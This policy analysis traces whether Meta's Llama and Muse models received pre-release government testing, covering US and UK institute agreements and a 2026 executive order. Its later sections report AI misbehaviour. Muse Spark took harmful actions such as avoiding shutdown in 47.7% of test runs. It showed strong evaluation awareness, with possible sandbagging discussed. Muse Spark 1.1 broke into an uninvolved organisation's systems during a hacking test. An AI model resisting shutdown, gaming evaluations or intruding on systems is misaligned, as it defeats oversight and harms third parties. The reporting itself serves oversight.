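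Narayan's answer does not show whether Meta, or any of the other three companies, had cooperated. He gave the same answer for all four, including Anthropic, whose upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet the institute had openly tested before release. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that he used the same words on 5 March when asked about the institute's assessment of Grok, xAI's model. Companies might also be less willing to share unreleased models if officials discussed them in Parliament.

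The government sounded more forthcoming in May 2026, when it said in reply to a question about Anthropic that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies prior to the deployment of models", according to Westminster Brief. Meta had launched Muse Spark the month before, and the government might well have meant to include Meta. But it did not name the companies, and "engaged" could mean a meeting or an exchange of documents. The reply is at most weak evidence that Meta and the institute were in contact.

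No public statement from the institute, a minister or Meta appears to settle whether the institute had access to Llama 3.1, Llama 4 or any Muse model before release. The April 2024 article is still the best evidence on access to Llama, but its findings may not apply to later models, because Google and Anthropic have each given the institute some models early and not others.

### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

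Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety tests. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, reports that a Google product head explained the missing safety report on 3 April by calling the release experimental, although anyone could use the model for free. It also says that on 9 April Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the British institute had been involved. When Google later updated its published information, according to the timeline, it mentioned outside testers but did not identify them.

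Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its safety commitments. Nolan (2025) covered the letter for Fortune in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME only in late August, after the letter, that the company had shared the model with the institute, and that it had done so after the March release. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers.

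In this case the silence did conceal a missed test. For five months the public could not tell whether the institute had seen the model early, late or not at all, until Google disclosed the timing. Anyone who assumed that Google was still cooperating as it had on Gemini Ultra would have been wrong. Meta's silence about Llama 4 could conceal either a missed test or one that went ahead. Google stated the timing without revealing anything technical about the model, so confidentiality is a poor reason for a company to withhold that fact after a launch.

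The letter also criticised Google for not saying whether the institute was among its outside testers. Meta made the same promise at Seoul to explain any part governments play in assessing its models, so it too should say publicly whether the institute has tested them.

### Anthropic's Mythos 5.1

Anthropic had worked closely with the institute in the spring of 2026. Anthropic considered its first Mythos model, announced in April, too dangerous to release publicly because it might find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star. Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

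Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a limited group of approved partners. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given the model to the British institute before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that this was the first major model withheld from the institute before launch. That claim is wrong if what Google told TIME about Gemini 2.5 Pro is true. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that this was a first for Anthropic, but that conflicts with Politico's account of the models Anthropic launched in March 2024. The earlier cases had evidently been forgotten by 2026, as one would expect when no official list of tests exists.

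The British government was less discreet this time. The Cabinet Office told IT Pro that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. So officials can depart from Narayan's rule when they choose, and they could presumably say whether the institute saw Llama 4, which has been public since April 2025.

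The reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 was only partly made public. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that the request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all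 launched on 22 September.

Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that people in Britain worried Washington would become the only reviewer of advanced models. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more capacity than the American one. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent tests mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expected American companies to withhold more models. He thought Britain could not count on early access for long because Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

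The White House request, like Clegg's remarks in April 2024, put the American institute ahead of the British one. But Clegg was defending Meta's own choice, while the 2026 request came from the US government. Anthropic had shared the first Mythos quickly, so it would be unfair to read its decision simply as reluctance to be tested.

The institute was also shut out for longer when the model was closed. It could download Llama 3 on the day of release, but it had to wait for Mythos 5.1 until Anthropic or the US government gave it access.

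On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed its request, leaving American developers free to give Britain early access again. Reuters relayed the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) but got no immediate comment from OpenAI, Anthropic or Trump's representatives. Meta launched Muse Wonder the next day. If the Telegraph was right, Meta could no longer cite a White House objection as a reason to withhold its next model from the British institute.

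## The US testing agreements and Meta's absence from them

When Nick Clegg said in April 2024 that Meta dealt mainly with the US AI Safety Institute, the institute had not announced any testing agreements. It announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Meta was still negotiating in June 2026, and there appears to have been no public announcement since then that it has signed.

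### The agreements of August 2024

Each company signed a voluntary memorandum of understanding. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. It would work with the companies on ways to measure the models' capabilities and risks, and to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute".

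The British role is awkward for Meta's position in April, when Clegg objected to going through a separate process in every country. Under the August agreements, a company signed with its own government and the British institute contributed to the feedback, which was close to the single process Clegg seemed to want.

NIST published only a summary of the memoranda, so outsiders don't know which models count as "major", how many weeks before launch the institute gets them, or whether it receives the weights or only API access. The summary also contains no promise to postpone a launch if the results are bad. Even so, the agreements went further than any pledge Meta had signed, because they gave a specific government body access before release.

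Meta's absence was not unusual at the time. Google, Microsoft and xAI had not signed either, and only two of the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023 had signed. Google had already let the British institute test Gemini Ultra early, so a company without an American agreement was not necessarily refusing government tests. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's director, called the two agreements "just the start", but the next ones came 20 months later.

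NIST's announcement gives no reason why other companies were absent and does not list the ones the institute had approached. Meta might have refused or still been negotiating, or the institute might not have asked it. Meta may also have been in less of a hurry than a company about to launch a model, since it had published Llama 3.1 five weeks earlier and did not release Llama 4 until April 2025. But an agreement signed at any time that autumn or winter would still have been early enough to cover Llama 4.

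### Meta's place in the research consortium

Meta did have a formal tie to the institute as a member of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the Commerce Department launched in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. Members helped the institute with guidelines on subjects such as red-teaming, risk management and labelling AI-generated content. Clegg may have had this work in mind when he spoke of a principal relationship.

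Membership in the consortium did not give the institute access to members' models. OpenAI and Anthropic were also members, and they would have had little reason to sign separate memoranda in August if the consortium had already covered testing.

Scale AI, a data company in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025, also worked with the institute without any agreement on access to Meta's models. Scale and the institute announced a research partnership in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The partnership's first product, in October 2026, was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. Scale tested about 30 leading models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale can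 build such tests for the government whether or not Meta allows their use on its unreleased models.

### What Llama went without

The agreements soon led the American and British institutes to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their tests included jailbreaks that were already public, and these usually got past the model's safeguards.

Anthropic could respond to a finding like that by tightening its filters for every user. It would have been less useful to Meta, because anyone with Llama's weights can train the refusals away. The institutes' tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development would have been more useful, because such tests help show what people could do with a model once its refusals are gone. Meta could have considered the results before it published the weights.

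### Three more companies in May 2026

The institute, by then called CAISI, announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

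NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the tests in more detail than the 2024 announcement does. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where officials can presumably draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that they could not share with a company.

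Tests without safeguards are particularly relevant to open-weight models, because the tester uses roughly the same model that someone would have after downloading Llama and removing its refusals. A classified test could also have checked Meta's 2023 judgement that the findings of its own weapons tests were "marginal".

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total may also include tests after release and other research, since NIST gave it directly after a sentence that covered both of these as well as tests before release. NIST did not list the models. Some could have been Llama models, since CAISI can download published weights without an agreement.

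Meta's absence was harder to explain by this point. Three of its largest competitors had just joined the two original signatories. While Meta was publishing its weights, it could at least argue that the institute would soon have full access along with everyone else, but this argument didn't apply to Muse Spark, which Meta had launched in April without releasing the weights.

### The executive order of June 2026

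Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced models on 2 June 2026, after abandoning an earlier version in May. The order created a second arrangement for government access, separate from CAISI's agreements.

Under the order, national security officials develop a classified process to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Officials also had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers.

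*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (Binary Breakaway, 2026) quotes the order's description of that framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

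The order's text places the 30 days of government access before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The lobbying firm BGR follows this wording in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), as do the law firms Morrison Foerster and Latham & Watkins. News reports differ on the timing. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) puts the 30 days before developers release models "more broadly", which most readers would take to mean the public launch.

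The difference can be weeks. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. Under the order's text, the government could have it from 2 August. If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch instead, the government would get it on 1 September, the same day as the banks. The two readings give the same date only if the developer releases the model to trusted partners and the public at once. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that the order does not define "trusted partners". The order also gives no separate date for a developer that has no such partners and releases directly to the public.

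Thirty days is also a maximum, and a developer can offer less time or none. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that bars reading this part of the order as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The draft that Trump abandoned in May allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

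The order is narrower than the testing agreements because it covers models based on their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently not be covered. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks that CAISI's successor evaluates. A developer that took part only in the framework could therefore go without testing for much of what CAISI's agreements were meant to cover.

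In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the NSA's role because the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models first and that government officials make the final decision. This would take extra time and money, but several of these centres already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved.

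### Washington's request to Meta

Three weeks after Trump signed the order, the New York Times reported that his administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for review. *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, by Mickle, Tan and Frenkel, cites four people familiar with the request, which officials had made in emails to the company. All four spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to discuss it publicly.

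According to these sources, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models with the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft, the five companies NIST named in its announcements, all had one. Amazon and Nvidia also build models and are not on the list, so whether Meta was the only one missing depends on which developers count as major.

Meta's spokesperson, Francis Brennan, told the newspaper on 23 June, "While we are working through the details, we hope to sign the agreement soon." This on-the-record statement establishes that Meta had not signed by that date, and it is much stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts. It also shows that Meta was willing, at least in public, to accept an agreement of this kind. The anonymous sources were less confident. They described negotiations between Meta's policy team and the Commerce Department,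 and it was unclear whether the two sides would agree.

Ben Kass, a Commerce Department spokesperson, played the story down. He said that CAISI regularly talked to companies about voluntary agreements and that this was "the very work CAISI is supposed to be doing". Neither he nor Brennan explained what was holding up the agreement. There is no public evidence that Meta objected to handing over weights or removing safeguards, though either is possible.

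Two government officials also told Mickle and colleagues that companies had been submitting models for several months as a goodwill gesture. If some companies did so before signing, Meta could also have shared models without an announced agreement, so its missing signature does not prove that CAISI had no early access to Muse Spark. But regular access seems unlikely, because officials would have had less reason to press Meta for reviews if it was already providing them.

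Anthropic's experience that month may have made an agreement look less attractive, because it showed that submitting a model for review does not protect a developer from later government action. Anthropic had given the administration its new model, Fable 5, to review, but the White House later gave the company less than 90 minutes to shut off access to it, citing national security. Two people with knowledge of the discussions said the concern came from a paper by Amazon researchers on a weakness that attackers could exploit.

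The same episode is a good argument for testing open-weight models early. The White House could tell Anthropic to shut off access because Anthropic controlled the service. Meta could not have carried out such an order for a downloadable model, so the government would have needed to find the weakness before release.

### The framework of August 2026

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time, but would not reveal its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A White House official said discussions now involved "many more" companies.

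Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists Meta among the companies whose representatives met officials to discuss the framework, and AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists it among the participating companies. Meta's attendance shows that it was talking to the government about early access, but a company could attend without agreeing to share a model.

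Meta had a particular reason to take part, because at least one of its models evidently had some of the hacking ability that the order was meant to address. In the same week, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed similar incidents.

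The executive order classifies the cyber benchmarks but not the framework. The White House kept the framework private anyway. An official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share material widely just because it was unclassified. Three unnamed sources told Axios that only companies in the process would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

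Because of this secrecy, a small developer may not know whether the government wants to see its model, and researchers cannot tell whether a company has followed the procedure. Nolan also quoted critics who worried that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. The trusted partners would get powerful models before their competitors, and the public doesn't know how officials choose the partners.

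What is known about the contents comes mainly from unnamed people briefed on the White House meetings. They described the main terms in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- During a review of up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment. Employees have limited access to it, and detailed logs record who uses it.
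- Officials from several parts of government take part in the review, and no single office runs it.
- Open models are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them after release.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage would make the results more relevant to what the public will use, but would leave the developer less time to fix anything the testers found.

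### What the exclusion would mean for open weights

If these sources are right, the government does not ask for early access to open models, which developers cannot recall once released. The exclusion seems to have come from the framework, since the publicly quoted parts of the order do not distinguish between open and closed models.

The promise not to restrict open models after release changes little, because officials have few practical ways to restrict weights that people have already copied. The exclusion of open models from review before release matters much more.

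The definition is also hard to apply. Every model is closed during development, because nobody outside the developer has the weights, so whether an unreleased model falls under the framework must depend on what the developer plans to do with it. Those plans can change, and a developer can release a model through its own service first and publish the weights months later. The published reports do not explain how the framework handles such cases.

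Meta's closed model Muse Wonder Full could have qualified for the framework in October if officials had judged it advanced and risky enough. Muse Spark Open, released three days later, was outside the framework because Meta published its weights. Reviewing Muse Spark 1.2, the closed model it was built from, would not have been enough, because Meta had trained the open version further.

There are reasonable arguments for the exclusion. American open models are generally weaker than the best closed ones, and officials with limited time may want to start with the strongest. Muse Spark Open might not have met the state-of-the-art condition anyway. Supporters of open models could also argue that a month's delay would hurt American developers competing with Chinese ones. Axios reported that rapid Chinese progress had reopened the debate on open models, and that the subject came up at the August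 meetings. Nvidia's staff attended, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met Trump the week before, but neither fact shows that Nvidia brought about the exclusion.

However, the order's purpose in giving trusted partners early access is to let them prepare critical infrastructure before a powerful model is available to everyone. They need this time at least as much when the model is open, because no developer can monitor downloaded copies for misuse.

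Since the framework is voluntary, a developer can decline a review and does not need to publish weights to avoid one. The exclusion of open-weight models matters because the government does not ask to review them, which leaves their developers under less pressure to agree to testing. A CAISI testing agreement is therefore more important for Meta's open models. NIST described the agreements without any exception for open weights, so one with Meta could cover a model like Muse Spark Open before its release.

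### Whether Meta has signed since June

The last clear evidence is Brennan's statement on 23 June 2026 that Meta hoped to sign soon. None of Meta, the Commerce Department or the institute appears to have announced a signature between July and early December.

Meta had other dealings with the government in those months, but they were not testing agreements. The White House announced no agreements after the August meeting, according to Campus Technology. Duball reported that the accord Meta signed on 29 September was a separate pledge focused on internal controls and independent audits. It did not commit Meta to giving the institute its models.

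The lack of an announcement is some evidence that Meta had not signed, because NIST publicly announced each earlier group of agreements and Meta would have had good reason to publicise its own after the story in June. But Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The reported pause applied to test results, not new agreements, though officials might have become more cautious about both.

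The pause was either incomplete or temporary. In late November the institute, by then called CAISSI, listed an assessment of GLM-5.2 as the news item on its main page. The Chinese company Z.ai had published that model's weights on 16 June, so the institute could test it without Z.ai's cooperation. The same page had no news of an agreement with Meta.

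## What Meta's own reports say about outside testers

A company can let a government test its model without announcing an agreement, so such a test might also appear in Meta's own reports. Meta has published some account of its safety work for every model in the table below. For Llama, it usually described outsiders by their expertise, not by name, but it has named several private testers of Muse.

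| Model | Outsiders identified | Timing and access | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Contract workers and vendors, alongside Meta staff | Before release, in several rounds | Crime, controlled substances, bad medical and financial advice |
| Llama 3 | Unnamed external weapons experts | Before release, comparing the model with web search | Chemical, biological and related weapons |
| Llama 3.1 | Unnamed weapons experts who helped design a study | Before release, with web search and other tools added to the model | Chemical and biological weapons |
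| Llama 4 | Unnamed experts who designed tests | Access not described | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Gray Swan, an external red team | Apollo had a near-final version, and the red team worked before launch | Alignment, hijacking of AI agents, jailbreaks |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Gray Swan, biosecurity consultants, Irregular | Irregular's test used reduced safeguards | Hijacking of agents, biological risks, hacking |
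| Muse Wonder | None publicly established | Unclear | Unclear |
| Muse Spark Open | None in the launch announcement | Unclear | Unclear |

None of the named testers is a government institute. The unnamed experts could include officials, and Meta might have kept a government test confidential. But Meta would have had good reason to mention such a test, especially after critics began asking about it in 2024.

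### Llama 2 to Llama 4

According to Meta's technical paper on Llama 2, more than 350 people red-teamed the model, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. Meta measured progress by the average number of prompts a tester could write in an hour that produced a forbidden answer. For the smallest model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. Meta also decided to delay the release of a version with 34 billion parameters because it hadn't had time to red-team it sufficiently.

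Most of this work measured how often the model gave answers it should have refused. That is a limited guide to the risk of an open model, because people can train the refusals away. It is more useful to measure what researchers call "uplift", which is the help a model gives someone to do harm that they couldn't have done with a search engine.

Meta's April 2024 model card for the first Llama 3 models describes an uplift test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Before release, external experts, whom Meta did not name, examined whether the model supplied accurate specialist knowledge and made misuse easier than web search alone would. That same month, Politico's sources said the British institute had no early access to Meta's next model.

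Meta described two uplift studies in its technical paper on Llama 3.1. In the chemical and biological study, pairs of participants had six hours to plan a fictitious attack, including how to acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver the agent. Some pairs had no formal training, and others had some scientific or operational experience. The control pairs could use only the internet. The rest also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, retrieve documents and run code. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored the plans.

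Meta found no significant uplift from the model, either overall or when it analyzed chemical attacks, biological attacks and model sizes separately. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks. The study's design is sensible because it compares people who have the model with people who don't. However, Meta reported its conclusion without the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the study might have missed.

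The second study was about hacking and had 62 participants, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each person first attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and the largest Llama 3.1 model. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Everyone used the model second, so practice should have made it look more helpful than it was, which makes the result more reassuring. But Meta employees ran the study, and all the participants were volunteers from inside the company.

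Meta gave much less detail about Llama 4 in April 2025. In the model card, it mentions expert-designed tests for chemical and biological weapons, and exercises to work out which abilities a model would need to enable a serious cyberattack. Meta concluded that Llama 4 would not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. It doesn't identify the experts or explain whether they tested the model themselves. Politico's report on British access had come out a year earlier, so there is little evidence about who outside Meta saw Llama 4 before its release.

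### What Meta's frameworks require

Two months before releasing Llama 4, Meta published the Frontier AI Framework, the safety framework it had promised at the Seoul summit (Meta, 2025). It covers only catastrophic risks from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Staff hold workshops to identify ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and test whether it has the abilities required. They then add protections, and a leadership team decides whether to release the model.

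Outside participation is optional under Meta's framework. Meta invites external specialists to the workshops "where relevant" and includes them in red-teaming of dangerous abilities "when appropriate". Meta could therefore follow the framework fully without any outsider testing a model before release.

In the main text, Meta presents governments as a source of advice, writing that its work on threats drew on "engagements with governments, external experts, and the wider AI community". At Seoul, Meta had agreed to explain how, if at all, governments take part in assessing its models. This phrase explains little, because it names no government and could refer to anything from a joint workshop to a conversation at a conference.

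The 2025 framework also left some doubt about which models it covered. In the introduction, Meta applied it to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, as the Seoul commitments did. In the definitions, Meta included only models that exceed them, which would let it leave out a model that matched its competitors' best but didn't surpass it.

Meta replaced this framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. The new framework adds loss of control to the risks and covers more kinds of model. It applies to any model likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in any risk area, even if competitors already have more capable ones. It also applies to any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, more than twice what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

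The new framework makes it easier for a model to be rated high-risk but softens the consequences. In 2025 a model got the highest rating if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a high rating if it would significantly help towards one. Now a model is high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. A high rating used to mean "Do not release" and now means "Deploy with mitigations", while the highest rating has changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

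These labels make the change look bigger than it is, since the 2025 version already required staff to use mitigations to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk. Still, under the new labels, Meta treats release with protections as the normal outcome. For an open model, this is safe only if the protections still work once someone else has the weights.

If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, the 2026 framework requires it to assume that attackers will retrain the model. Meta must also train the model in dangerous subjects itself, to estimate how capable others could make it. An outside tester with only API access could not do this training.

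The 2026 framework still doesn't require an outside test before release. Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk rate the models and decide whether to deploy them, with help from external experts "where appropriate". Meta promised that its safety reports would describe the access it gives outside evaluators, which would make the evaluators' findings easier to judge.

Governments have a slightly larger role, mostly in a footnote about the workshops. Meta writes that for certain catastrophic risks, the work "will necessarily include working with government officials" because they have the knowledge needed for a proper assessment. This is notable for a company that had no announced testing agreement, but the officials would help identify threats, which they could do without seeing the model. The framework doesn't name the American or British institute, or NIST. Meta also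 says it will give "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from its internal use of advanced models, again "as appropriate".

### Muse Spark's results and its outside testers

Muse Spark was the first model Meta released under the new framework. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rated the model high-risk for chemical and biological threats before safeguards. In some tests, its practical knowledge of laboratory work was well above that of human experts, and Meta could not rule out that it would substantially help someone carry out an attack. Meta rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "moderate or lower" and judged the model fit for release.

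The safeguards include refusals, systems that deter persistent misuse, and monitoring for suspicious patterns over time. In Meta's tests on a set of dangerous biology questions, its system refused or answered safely 98% of the time, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta could not depend on the refusals or the monitoring if it published the weights.

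Meta also compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on the steps most likely to stop a real attacker. One was close to Muse Spark. It scored 53.3 to Muse Spark's 66.7 on chemical threats, slightly higher than Muse Spark on biological threats, and the same on carrying out an attack. The other two scored far lower. Some of the ability that earned Muse Spark its high rating was therefore already available for download.

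The high rating came from Meta's own assessment. Outsiders contributed more to testing the safeguards and the model's behaviour:

- An external team of human testers found "a handful of valid jailbreaks", and Meta fixed most of them before launch.
- Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested whether hidden instructions in documents or web pages could hijack the model when it acted as an agent. Muse Spark was more vulnerable than the other models Gray Swan evaluated.
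- Apollo Research examined the model's alignment.

Under third-party red-teaming, Meta also lists results from FORTRESS, a set of dangerous requests created by researchers at Scale AI, which Meta partly owns. FORTRESS is still useful, and Muse Spark did worse on it than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so Meta was not hiding bad results. But a published test that a developer can run on its own model is a weaker check than an independent team choosing its own attacks.

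Meta ran its own capability tests on a version of Muse Spark without the training that makes it refuse requests. In its summary of the outside assessments, Meta doesn't say whether any outside tester received this version, although developers often give such models to the American institute.

Before the full launch of Muse Spark, Meta gave early versions to a small percentage of its product users, after a preliminary assessment and with chemical and biological protections switched on. This was a limited rollout, and counting those users as outside testers would be misleading.

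Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta again rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards, and could not rule out the same rating for cyberattacks. On Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking challenges, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 65.4% to 92.9%. Meta again judged that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

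Consultants with decades of experience in biodefence and biosecurity supported Meta's biological assessment of the new model. In Gray Swan's test, hijacking attacks succeeded on the first attempt 0.3% of the time, down from 6.1% for the original Muse Spark.

### Apollo's finding about evaluation awareness

Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. This ability, which researchers call evaluation awareness, makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

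Meta ran a follow-up study of 20 evaluations and found evidence that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in three of them. Meta says that none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or decisions about launching the model, and that they mainly involved external tests whose materials were public.

A model may recognise public test materials because it saw them in training. In Meta's tests, Muse Spark's output included a suspicion that it was being evaluated in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2% of samples from Meta's internal ones. This difference supports using testers who keep their questions private, as government institutes can. But private questions don't fully solve the problem, because Muse Spark often recognised Apollo's tests, which were also internal.

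A model's own words are also limited evidence, because it could recognise a test without mentioning it. Meta acknowledged a related problem with its tests for deliberate underperformance, where a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible. Meta did not find sufficient evidence that Muse Spark was doing this on its dangerous-capability tests, where the model rarely mentioned being tested.

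One result from the next model is hard to interpret for this reason. In a public test of whether an AI agent will take harmful actions, for instance to avoid being shut down, Muse Spark took them 47.7% of the time and Muse Spark 1.1 took them 1.1% of the time. Meta's framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable rate once a model reaches certain abilities. Meta probably made the model somewhat safer in the three months between the two, and may have made it much safer, but a model that is better at recognising a well-known test could produce the same drop. Independent testers with new scenarios would be the best people to find out how much safer the model became.

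### The break-in during Irregular's test

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into the systems of an organisation that had no part in the security test the model was undergoing. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, was running the test for Meta. The model was supposed to solve a hacking exercise without internet access, but Irregular had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected. The model got online and entered the organisation's systems through a security weakness.

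US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester gave this account in a letter she sent to Mark Zuckerberg two days after the disclosure. Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that the incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic showed an urgent need for federal oversight, including standards for how companies contain models during tests.

The break-in is surprising given the evaluation report Meta had published in July. Muse Spark 1.1 did well on self-contained puzzles, but on CyScenarioBench, a harder test of realistic attacks, it succeeded only 0.5% of the time, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5. The organisation Muse Spark entered may have had weak security, in which case the incident is weak evidence of how the model would do against a well-defended target. Even so, the model was evidently not harmless to real systems, despite its low score.

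The incident also complicates the case for outside testing, because mistakes are more dangerous when a model's safeguards are reduced for a test. A government institute would face the same problem, although a classified facility might be better isolated. The sensible response is to require better containment from all testers, public and private, because models would still have these abilities if nobody tested for them.

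Senator Blunt Rochester asked whether Meta had told any federal agency about the incident and, if so, which agency, when, and what information it had shared. She also asked whether Meta's staff had been monitoring the test in real time, how the model differed from the public version, and whether any Meta model had done something similar before. She wanted written answers by 7 September.

The question about federal agencies was natural because Meta had no announced testing agreement, and so no obvious channel for reporting such an incident to the American institute. In its framework, Meta promises to report critical incidents "as appropriate" but doesn't name a recipient. Meta had contact with officials at the White House meeting on 4 August, the day before the disclosure, and Nolan reports that the companies there agreed to the voluntary review framework. Neither Nolan's report nor the senator's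 letter shows whether Meta told officials at the meeting about the break-in.

Under the April framework, Meta should also update a model's safety report promptly when a major incident changes its risk assessment. Breaking into an outside organisation would seem to qualify. Meta could argue that the public version had safeguards the tested version lacked, but it would then need to explain why the incident left its assessment unchanged.

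### Closing and reopening the weights

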